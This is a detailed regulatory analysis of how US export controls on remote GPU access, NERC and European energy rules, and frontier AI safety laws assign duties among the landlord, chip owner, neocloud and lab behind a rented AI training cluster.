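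The rule can apply to a data center in any country except the United States. Its main targets are data centers outside embargoed countries that serve customers from those countries, although Johnson describes it as restricting exports to data centers in embargoed countries. If a Chinese lab rented a cluster in Texas, the rule would appear not to apply, because nobody would be exporting the chips. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have covered that case by requiring the provider to identify the lab and report its training runs.

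The United States can bind a Malaysian company in this way because a GPU that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes remains subject to US export regulations after each sale. The regulations usually exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but this rule has no such exemption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Installing the chips in a foreign-made server therefore does not exempt them.

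Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because the Bureau does not consider them the same threat to national security. This exemption depends on the job the customer is running, and the same GPUs can rank videos and later train a language model. A neocloud renting out bare-metal servers would largely have to rely on what the customer tells it about the job.

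### What a chip seller can know about the final user

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers, so a seller is safer if it asks who will use the chips. Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers. The original source for this is The Information, a technology news site.

Such a list would be useful in the example cluster because Nvidia may have no contract with the lab. Nvidia sells to the special-purpose company, or perhaps to a server maker in between. But the list could go out of date, since customers can easily change during a five-year lease. It might also omit companies that get capacity through the lab or a hyperscaler, although the rule covers indirect access too.

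The neocloud would have to check its contract before handing over the list. CoreWeave's permission to name OpenAI to its lenders, for example, would not by itself allow it to name OpenAI to a chip supplier.

### How many chips reach the limit?

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in American export rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the problem with number formats in the proposed American cluster report.

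| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | About 40,000 | 300 |

If GB200s come in racks of 72, four racks total about 11.5 million TPP, and a fifth would put the customer over the limit. The example cluster totals 2 billion TPP, about 167 times the limit.

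The limit therefore covers rentals far too small for frontier training. At 34% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Because TPP measures speed and ignores the length of the rental, a Chinese company that rented 1,000 GB200s for a weekend would seem to exceed the limit, while one that rented 250 for five years would not.

The limit seems to apply to the total computing power that goes to covered customers, whatever the size of the site. If one Chinese company rented 250 of the example cluster's GPUs, the neocloud would stay under the limit. A second Chinese customer renting another 250 would probably put the neocloud over it.

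Capacity at several sites also counts together if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites with 250 GB200s each for the same customer would each be under the limit if unconnected, but would total 30 million TPP if linked. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers. In a layered lease, the three buildings could have three landlords and the chips three owners, and perhaps only the neocloud would know that the sites were linked.

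### When the customer changes and the chips stay where they are

If the example cluster were in Malaysia and its American lab left after two years, the neocloud could rent all 50,000 GPUs to a Chinese lab. The Bureau addresses this kind of change in the rule's introduction. If a data center starts supplying significant computing power to covered customers after the original export, the party responsible for getting the license is "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer".

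Export law can treat chips as transferred even if they haven't moved, because the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Morrison Foerster reads the new rule as covering a change from a permitted use to supplying covered customers above the limit. The rule applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale.

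"Owner" and "operator" are as ambiguous here as in other laws, and each could mean either of two companies in the example. But the phrase ends with "other party making the transfer", which implies that the owner and the operator need a license only if they make the transfer themselves. On that reading, whoever changed the use of the chips needs the license.

In this case, that is the neocloud, because it signed the new customer. The landlord still leases out the same hall, and the special-purpose company still leases the same chips to the same neocloud. The special-purpose company would have a weaker position if its lease let it veto new customers and it had approved the Chinese lab.

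The answer is less clear if the neocloud does nothing. Suppose a Chinese company buys a European lab that has exclusive use of 50,000 GPUs. The lab now has a Chinese ultimate parent, but its contract with the neocloud is unchanged. One could argue that the lab or its new parent made the transfer, or that the neocloud made one by keeping the servers running after it learned of the sale. Or perhaps nobody made one, since the chips have the same user and do the same work. A careful neocloud would write the lab's contract to require advance notice of any change in ownership and to let the neocloud suspend service until it had a license.

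A lab could also let another company use some of its capacity. If a Chinese company got 1% of the cluster, or 500 GPUs, it would have 20 million TPP, and neither the neocloud nor the landlord would probably notice. The lab would then be the "other party making the transfer", and possibly the only company in the chain that knew about it. A limit on resale like the one in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would give the neocloud a claim against the lab and some evidence of its own good faith, but it would not help the neocloud detect the resale.

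It is also unclear whether selling access to a finished model counts as supplying computing power. A Chinese company that bought answers from a chatbot could not run its own software on the GPUs. But the rule covers direct or indirect access "to or for" a covered company, and a very large order of model output might use several hundred GPUs full-time on the customer's behalf. Only the lab would have the sales records to show this use.

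Companies that don't need a license themselves can still break the law. The export regulations forbid anyone to finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The landlord stores the chips, and the special-purpose company's lenders finance them. If they learned that the neocloud was serving a Chinese lab without a required license, they could break this rule by continuing to do so. Deliberately ignoring obvious signs of a violation also counts as knowledge, so a lender has good reason to require in the loan agreement that the neocloud screen its customers.

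### Services that began before the rule

Data centers that were already supplying covered customers when the rule took effect must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions". The rule's introduction places this duty on "any data center". A data center is not a legal person, and the sentence doesn't specify which of the companies behind it must apply.

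The definition of a transfer may explain why the stated consequence concerns future exports. If a neocloud keeps the same customer on the same chips, neither the use nor the user changes, so there may be no new transfer for the Bureau to license. The Bureau can still make it hard for the neocloud to get more chips. That is a serious threat to a neocloud, which must keep buying new chips to stay competitive, but it matters little to a special-purpose company that exists to own one batch of chips, or to a landlord that buys none.

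Morrison Foerster objects that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of Chinese companies' earlier remote use of data centers. If the 2009 opinion was correct, supplying computing power to such a company was not an export, and data center operators could reasonably have relied on the Bureau's position. But the Bureau also states that existing controls already required a license to export advanced chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent. A neocloud that ordered 50,000 GPUs to fulfill one Chinese lab's contract arguably obtained them for that lab, even though it never gave up possession. That argument would be weak for a public cloud with thousands of customers. Exclusive use could therefore make an old rental riskier under American law. It also makes it doubtful whether a cluster counts as a cloud service in Europe.

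The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million TPP limit and on how linked sites are added up. Wiley sees a smaller break with the past, concluding that the rule narrows the Bureau's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. Renting to a French or Malaysian customer still requires no license for remote access, and neither does renting to a Chinese company below the limit.

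Another complaint is about who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a Bureau rule written outside the Bureau. A neocloud unsure what "other party" means will presumably ask the Bureau, but its staff may not have chosen the term.

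### An American lab in a Malaysian cluster

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them. The Bureau considers the risk that someone will pass chips on to a prohibited buyer higher than normal in those countries. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan.

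Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this license if the Bureau receives monthly reports. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports, so a seller such as Nvidia might have to report on a cluster that other companies own and run.

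Suppose a Malaysian neocloud wants 50,000 GPUs for a cluster that only an American lab will use. The neocloud, not the lab, will take delivery of the chips, and both the neocloud and its special-purpose company are Malaysian. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, so it is one of these two companies. The exemption therefore applies only if the lab counts as the "end user".

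The lab probably isn't the end user under the export regulations, although it would be in ordinary English because it will use every GPU for five years. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. The lab's engineers are in California, and the lab receives a service. The 2009 opinion also counts against treating the lab as the end user. If a Chinese company that rents computing power hasn't received a chip, then neither has an American company that does the same.

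The better reading is therefore that this shipment needs a license. This reading also fits the Bureau's concern about diversion, since the Malaysian companies are the ones that could physically remove the chips. The lab could reasonably reply that a tenant paying for 50,000 GPUs would soon notice if a few thousand disappeared. Having the lab as a tenant should help the neocloud's license application, even if it doesn't remove the need for a license.

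Remote use by a Chinese lab is therefore enough to make the chips require a license, but remote use by an American lab probably doesn't exempt them. The table covers cases where the special-purpose company belongs to the same corporate group as the neocloud and all the customers are above the limit.

| Neocloud in Malaysia | Lab | License because the chips go to Malaysia | License because of the remote customer |
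|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | American | Probably | No |
| Subsidiary of an American company | American | No, if monthly reports are filed | No |
| Subsidiary of an American company | French | Probably not, if monthly reports are filed | No |
| Subsidiary of an American company | Chinese | Probably not, if monthly reports are filed | Yes |
| Malaysian company | Chinese | Yes | Yes |

The nationality of the neocloud's parent company therefore seems to matter more for this exemption than the lab's. A French lab could use an American neocloud's cluster in Malaysia under the exemption, while an American lab renting from a Malaysian neocloud might have to wait for the neocloud to get a license.

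If outside investors own the special-purpose company, it might be a Delaware company with an American parent that buys the chips, leases them to the Malaysian neocloud and claims to be an American consignee. That claim should probably fail, because the Delaware company would never receive the chips in any practical sense. But if the Bureau identified the consignee only by who held title to the chips, the claim would succeed, and the exemption would depend on how the neocloud had financed its hardware.

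The lab could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting up a Malaysian subsidiary to lease the chips directly from the special-purpose company, and hiring the neocloud to run them. A company with an American parent would then receive and use the chips. Lenders might already want this structure in Europe, where it could keep the lab from using the Data Act's right to leave.

### The AI Diffusion Rule counted chips by owner

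The November rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* combined controls on advanced chips with a new control on the weights of certain AI models and several new license exceptions. The chip controls applied worldwide, and companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). The Bureau announced that month that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

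One exception let sellers export up to 26.9 million TPP of computing power, or about 1,700 H100s, each year to any one "ultimate consignee" without a license. For this purpose, the consignee was the company that owned the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

In the example cluster, the allowance would have belonged to the special-purpose company. A seller can check ownership from the purchase documents, but investors can easily divide it. In theory, about 75 special-purpose companies, each with its own allowance, could have bought the whole cluster in one year for one neocloud and one lab. The Bureau would presumably have treated such an obvious arrangement as evasion. Two or three financing companies at one site would have been harder to challenge, because lenders often have ordinary reasons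 for wanting separate companies.

Dividing ownership of the chips doesn't get around the November rule's limit on remote access, because the limit applies to the total computing power that covered customers can use. The disadvantage is that a regulator needs the neocloud's customer records to calculate that total.

### Approving the operator in advance

Under the validated end-user program, the Bureau of Industry and Security examines a company once and then lets exporters ship specified items to the company's approved sites without a license for each order. The Bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an approved company can get AI chips and other equipment "necessary for a data center" more quickly, though not in countries under an American arms embargo.

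Reviewers look at the applicant's customers and its physical and digital security. In the example cluster, the neocloud would be the natural applicant, because the special-purpose company has no staff and the landlord cannot see who logs in. The neocloud would still need the landlord's help to show that nobody could carry chips out of the building.

Export approval belongs to the company that applied for it, so it might not transfer to a new operator. If a neocloud became insolvent and a guarantor took over its lease, as Google may do at Cipher's site in Texas, the guarantor could end up with controlled chips but not the approval under which they were exported. This problem would arise only at sites abroad, where a neocloud's lenders would want to know in advance whether a replacement operator could get its own approval.

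Hogan Lovells noted that the Diffusion Rule would have added baseline security obligations for approved companies from January 15, 2026. The original data center program dates from 2024, so the repeal of the Diffusion Rule does not by itself end the program.

In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau agreed to consider some chip exports to China and Macau case by case. One condition is that the ultimate consignee use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. If "consignee" meant the owner, as it did under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small exports, a special-purpose company would have to check customers it had never dealt with. If it meant the company that received and ran the chips, the neocloud would do the checks.

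### A bill to control remote access directly

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. It will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The act would make restrictions on remote access easier to defend in court. A neocloud challenging the November rule could argue that Congress gave Commerce power over the movement of goods and technology, and that a new customer logging in to the same servers moves neither. An explicit power over remote access would largely defeat that argument. It could also let Commerce require a license when a Chinese lab rents a cluster in Texas, since that rental involves no export or in-country transfer that Commerce could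 regulate otherwise.

Commerce would still have to decide who needed the license, but it is easier to hold one company responsible for giving access than for making a transfer. The neocloud gives the lab its passwords and can withhold them until the neocloud has a license. If the lab rented through a hyperscaler, the neocloud would give access to the hyperscaler, which would give it to the lab. The regulations would then have to specify whether one license was enough and, if so, which company had to get it.

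## Who answers for the cluster's energy use and its effect on the power grid?

Unlike export law, which follows the chips, electricity law starts with the building and its grid connection. American regulators are now writing the first national grid-reliability standards for data centers, which would bind whoever owns or operates the site. In the example cluster, most of these duties would fall on the landlord. The lab would probably not have to register, even though its jobs largely determine how much power the site draws from one minute to the next. European law focuses more on how efficiently a data center uses energy. Germany divides that responsibility between the company that runs the building and the company that runs the servers.

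### Why grid regulators turned to data centers

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, every company registered in the category it covers must follow it in the United States. Until now, those categories have mostly covered companies that generate, carry or distribute electricity.

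Grid operators worry about data centers partly because the centers can disconnect from the grid without warning. When a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip, a data center may protect its servers by switching to its own batteries and generators. If many do so at once, power plants are suddenly producing far more than customers are using, and the grid's voltage and frequency swing. NERC had studied such disturbances at data centers in Virginia and cryptocurrency mines in Texas before it decided in February 2026 to extend its programs to large loads, according to *NERC Update* (2026) by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid.

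On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for "computational loads" by December 31, along with the definitions needed to register the companies responsible. NERC had already planned to file by then, but the commissioners wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gave, so FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made the date binding. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

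Six days after the order, a fault occurred on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, in the utility Dominion's part of the PJM grid. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. The line's protection cleared the fault normally, but demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. That drop of nearly 3,800 megawatts was equivalent to switching off about 38 clusters the size of the example. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

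PJM brought supply and demand back within its control limit in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows. It recorded large swings in voltage and frequency but found no significant effect on reliability. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that the chair of PJM's operating committee concluded that the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. In August NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited the event in a letter urging industry executives to get the new standards passed on the first ballot.

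### From one registered entity to two

NERC's April draft had a single category, the "computational load entity", defined as the end user, or host of end users, that received electric power for servers, storage and networking hardware. A company would have had to register if it hosted at least 1 megawatt of this equipment and contributed to a combined load of at least 20 megawatts that connected to the grid at a single point at 60 kilovolts or more.

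This wording works badly for a layered lease. The landlord hosts the neocloud, which hosts the lab, and each could point to the next company as the end user. The draft could also have led to too many companies being registered. In a colocation building with 20 tenants of 1 megawatt each, the landlord and all 20 tenants might have met the tests.

The law firm Snell & Wilmer warned in July that the rules might affect owners, tenants, colocation providers and hosts, who would have to work out which of them was responsible. Its *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) adds that a registered host may need contractual rights to get information from a tenant that controls the equipment, and to make that tenant meet technical requirements.

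On August 19 NERC replaced the single category with two. A Computational Load Owner "owns and maintains" a Computational Load Site, and a Computational Load Operator operates one. A site is one or more buildings, structures or installations at a single location that draw power from the grid and primarily contain information technology for purposes such as AI training. NERC (2026) said the revision responded to comments on the April draft, but in its notice it gave no specific reason for the split. Under the revision, the tests apply to the whole site, so nobody has to count each tenant's servers.

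NERC also raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts of total connected load and 100 kilovolts. Figures in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) help explain the choice. Brinckman, who works for the utility CenterPoint Energy, estimates that American data center load will be about 79,500 megawatts by the end of 2027, including new sites. The August thresholds would cover 86% of that load, while a 75-megawatt threshold, which Texas already uses for its own large-load rules, would cover 80%.

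The standards passed their final ballot in October. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that the package kept the 50-megawatt and 100-kilovolt thresholds and still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. In November, NERC submitted its proposal to FERC, and PJM submitted a separate one, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). Brinckman had expected FERC to approve NERC's standards in the first quarter of 2027.

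### What the first three standards require

The three standards assign separate tasks to utilities, site owners and site operators. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes them as they stood in August, and the version before FERC may differ in detail.

| Standard | Utilities and grid operators | Site owner | Site operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLO-001: connection and modeling | Set connection requirements and study how each new site would affect the grid | Cooperate with the studies; supply data for computer models of the site and show that the models match the equipment | No main duty |
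| CLO-002: operations | Specify the data they need; keep a line of communication with the site | Supply data; comply with operating instructions | Supply data; keep staff reachable and train them to take spoken instructions and follow them |
| CLO-003: protection and recording | Install recorders at any main transformer they own | Record when circuit breakers open and close; install recorders at any main transformer it owns; coordinate protection settings | No main duty |

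Under CLO-001, the model data must include the settings that determine when the site disconnects, how it recovers after a disturbance, how much of its load is computing equipment, and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment. The data must be no more than 13 months old, and a significant change to the site requires an earlier update. Each planning coordinator, the body that plans the grid in a region, defines which changes are significant.

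On July 22, the three standards would have given planners a better idea of when the Virginia data centers would disconnect, and better recordings afterwards, but they would not have required the data centers to stay connected. "Ride-through" rules, which would require a site to keep drawing power through a brief disturbance, are planned for the next round of standards. Meier describes a proposal that would set minimum performance for voltage and frequency disturbances and for how quickly demand returns afterwards. Its drafters would still have to decide where to measure performance, how to treat cooling equipment, and how much to require of sites already running.

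Breaking these reliability rules could bring federal penalties of more than $1 million a day. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm's response to the April draft, warned data center developers of "substantial" enforcement risk. The companies taking on that risk may be real-estate ventures with no experience of grid regulation.

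### Who would register for the example cluster?

The example site is twice the 50-megawatt threshold. A site of that size would usually connect at more than 100 kilovolts, so the August definitions would normally cover it.

The landlord is the natural Owner because it owns the building and the grid connection, and its staff maintain them. The special-purpose company owns only the building's contents. Its 50,000 GPUs account for most of the site's demand and are arguably an "installation" themselves, but the company has no staff to maintain them, so it probably doesn't have to register.

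The wording "owns and maintains" could leave a site with no Owner if a lease passes maintenance to the tenant. In Ward County, for example, Ionic Digital owns the site, but Nscale's subsidiary pays for maintenance. If that subsidiary also does the work, neither company both owns and maintains the site. FERC would presumably reject that reading, but NERC could avoid the argument by writing "owns or maintains" or by using only one of the two tests.

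Who counts as the "Operator" is less clear, because the landlord runs the building but the neocloud runs the servers that make it a Computational Load Site. The landlord fits better, because the Operator's main duty under CLO-002 is to answer a call from the grid operator and act on it, and the landlord's staff control the breakers. But the neocloud could reduce demand more selectively by shutting down only some racks. If the lease also put the neocloud in charge of the transformers and cooling, the neocloud would almost certainly be the Operator.

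At Stargate Abilene, the real-estate joint venture would be the Owner and Crusoe would probably be the Operator. Oracle and OpenAI might not be registered. At Colossus, SpaceX would be both Owner and Operator.

CLO-003 avoids part of this difficulty by making the owner of the main power transformer, who may be the site owner or a utility, responsible for the recorders. Anyone can use the purchase and connection documents to establish who owns a transformer, but "operates a site" covers several activities that different companies may perform.

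### The lab can move the load without registering

The lab doesn't own, maintain or operate the building, so the August definitions would not cover it. The April draft might have covered it, because the lab is an end user of the computing equipment. But the lab could have argued that it receives a computing service, and that the landlord or the neocloud receives the electricity.

FERC's rules might allow a broader category. They require each "user, owner and operator of the Bulk-Power System" to register, as Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for Texas, reminded the industry. NERC has used the words "owner" and "operator" for data centers but has not created a category for users. The neocloud would fit such a category fairly easily because its servers consume the power. Including the lab would mean treating a company that logs in from another state as a user of the local grid, which a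 court might not accept.

The lab nevertheless has a large effect on the site's demand. In a typical training run, thousands of GPUs calculate in step, then wait briefly while they exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall together every few seconds. If the run crashes, demand can drop by tens of megawatts almost at once, even though nothing is wrong with the building or the grid. When the cluster serves a chatbot instead, demand follows the number of people using it.

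Suppose the landlord has to report the expected behavior of the computing equipment under CLO-001. It knows the rating of its transformers but not whether the lab plans to train one large model or serve several smaller ones. It would have to ask the neocloud, which would have to ask the lab. Confidentiality terms like those in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would make this harder, because the landlord's legal duty to report would not necessarily release the neocloud from its promise to the lab. The neocloud and the lab would need to agree in advance on a description general enough for the lab to accept and detailed enough for a grid planner to use.

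The lab might also switch the cluster from training to serving users in the third year of the lease. This would change the pattern of electricity demand, even though the chips, electrical transformers and contract stayed the same. The landlord might have to update its data early, depending on how the planning coordinator defines a significant change, but it might not notice the switch.

An emergency raises a similar problem. Suppose the grid operator tells the site to cut 30 megawatts. The landlord can open breakers, which may crash a training run across the whole cluster. The neocloud can shut down selected racks. The lab can do the least damage, by saving its work and pausing a job, but only the landlord has a duty to obey the instruction. Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* (2026) advises companies to identify who manages AI workloads separately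 from who registers, because the two may be different organizations.

There is still a good argument for leaving the lab out. A grid operator needs one company at the site that it can reach at any hour, and doesn't need to know which model is running. The landlord can smooth short swings in demand with batteries, whatever the lab does. It can also require the neocloud to limit how fast demand changes, and the neocloud can pass that limit on to the lab. This works well if the leases include the limit from the start, but a landlord that signed a 15-year lease before NERC wrote its standards may have no right to add one.

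The coming ride-through rules will probably divide the equipment further. The landlord usually owns the large backup systems that switch a hall to batteries. Each server rack also has its own power supplies, which can shut down when the voltage falls too far. In the example, the special-purpose company owns these power supplies and the neocloud controls them, so the load could drop even if the landlord set its own equipment correctly. A standard that measured performance at the grid connection would hold the landlord responsible for both the backup systems and the rack power supplies.

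### EU law: reports from data center owners and operators

The EU already has some connection rules comparable to NERC's. Its 2016 network code on demand connection requires new facilities on the transmission grid to stay connected within set ranges of voltage and frequency. It places most duties on the "demand facility owner", which in the example is the landlord. The code applies to factories as well as data centers, regardless of what happens inside the building.

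The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive tells member states to require annual information from the "owners and operators" of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is enough to power only about 240 GB200s. A 2024 regulation lists the figures that operators must send to a European database by May 15 each year, including total energy use, the computing equipment's share of it, water use and reused heat.

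The regulation distinguishes data centers by who supplies the equipment. In a colocation data center, "one or multiple customers" install and manage their own servers. In a co-hosting data center, the operator supplies both the building and the servers as a service. Having only one tenant therefore doesn't change a data center's category, though it does matter in the dispute over whether an exclusive cluster is a "shared" cloud.

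If the example cluster were in Finland, it would be a colocation data center, with the landlord as its operator and the neocloud as its customer. The neocloud leases the servers from a special-purpose company, but that doesn't affect the classification. If one company provided everything from the building to the servers, as SpaceX does at Colossus, the same kind of cluster would be a co-hosting data center.

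The landlord can read most of the energy and water figures from its own meters. The database also covers server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic, which the landlord has to get from the neocloud. None of the figures would identify a training run. An annual total could show that the cluster was busy all year but not the second-by-second swings in power use that concern grid operators.

### Germany: separate duties for the building and the servers

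Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes further by regulating both the operator of a data center and the operator of information technology inside it, typically a colocation customer with its own servers. Both must run an energy or environmental management system and, at the size of the example cluster, have it certified. Each must also report on its own part of the site.

The landlord would be the data center operator and have the more demanding duties. The act limits power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. A data center that opens in July 2026 or later must achieve a ratio of 1.2 or lower within two years, which allows up to 20 megawatts of cooling and other overhead for every 100 megawatts of computing. The operator must also use renewable electricity and, with some exceptions, reuse part of the waste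 heat.

The neocloud best fits the term "operator of the information technology" because it leases, monitors and repairs the servers. The lab decides what the servers compute, but it is the neocloud's customer in the ordinary sense of the word. The special-purpose company owns the servers but does not operate them.

Even under this division, the landlord's ratio depends partly on the lab's decisions. Cooling systems and transformers use some energy even when the servers do little, so the ratio usually gets worse when a hall is half empty or its GPUs are idle. If the lab left much of the cluster idle for months, the landlord could miss its target even though its own equipment worked perfectly. The lab could also waste electricity on badly written training code without affecting the ratio much, because the calculation counts all the energy that reaches the servers as useful.

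| Company | NERC, April draft | NERC, August draft | EU energy reporting | German act of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Probably, as host | Owner and probably Operator | Yes | Yes, as data center operator |
| Special-purpose company | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Neocloud | Probably, as host or end user | Possibly Operator | No, but the landlord needs its figures | Yes, as operator of the servers |
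| Lab | Doubtful | No | No | Probably not |

If NERC followed the German model in one respect, by registering the neocloud for the servers and the landlord for the site, the neocloud would have its own duty to supply data about how the equipment behaves. It would also have a much stronger answer to a customer who objected that the data was confidential. American air-pollution law also addresses both owners and operators, but NERC's two categories both refer to the site, so one company can easily fall into both.

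Germany may not keep its version, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to simplify the act and cut it back to what EU law requires. The EU rules apply mainly to the data center's owner and operator, so a strict cutback could remove the neocloud's separate duties. The landlord would then have to obtain the neocloud's figures by contract.

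## Which AI safety duties stay with the lab when it rents its cluster?

Almost all AI safety duties stay with the lab, because the main laws on frontier AI bind the company that trains or releases a model, whoever owns the chips. A lab that rents the example cluster therefore has the same duties under those laws as a lab that built its own. This makes the regulated company much easier to identify than under export or electricity law. The hardest duty to carry out in a rented building is protecting the model's weights from theft, because other companies control the doors, the firmware and much of the network.

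### The words that bind the lab

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The rules bind a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply wherever the provider is based, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this.

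Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if company A has company B develop a model and then releases it, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its own model to an online repository that company C hosts. A neocloud that only keeps the servers running is less involved with the model than B is, so it is very unlikely to count as the provider.

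The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can change this threshold. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

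California's SB 53 binds a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates (companies under common control), exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A neocloud's revenue would count only if the neocloud belonged to the same group as the lab.

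New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original version defined large developers by computing power, and that the 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment in March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

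| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bound | Provider of a general-purpose model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Threshold for the main safety duties | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Time for the example cluster to reach the compute threshold | Under 3 days | About 27 days | About 27 days |
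| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU and state definitions start to apply at different points. A lab that trains a model and never releases it might not be a provider in the EU. However, the Commission's guidelines count some internal uses, such as using the model in a process essential to a service for others, as placing it on the market. California's definition applies as soon as a lab starts training.

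The EU and California definitions would also give different results if a lab paid a neocloud's engineers to design and run a training job. Under the EU definition, the lab would still be the provider. Under California's, both companies could be frontier developers, because the neocloud might have "trained" the model and the lab might have "initiated the training". This shouldn't affect an ordinary bare-metal rental, where the lab's own staff start and manage the training.

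In New York, the location of the cluster can matter too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A lab with chatbot users in New York meets that test wherever its cluster is. But a lab that trained an unreleased model in one of the halls Fluidstack leases upstate would probably also meet it, because the cluster is in the state.

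### Adding up a training run across several hosts

Because these thresholds apply to a model, the lab has to add up the computing it did for that model on every cluster it used. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lab can calculate the amount for each cluster in much the same way as a neocloud could from its billing records, but using the share of peak speed that the lab achieved or expects to achieve. At 34% of peak, the example cluster performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

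Suppose the lab splits its work among the example cluster and two others of the same size, each run by a different neocloud, and achieves the same rate on all three.

| Work | Cluster | Days | Operations | Counts in the EU? | Counts in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Example cluster | 18 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Second | 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
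| Generating private training data with another model | Third | 5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Unclear |
| Safety tests | Example cluster | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Probably not |

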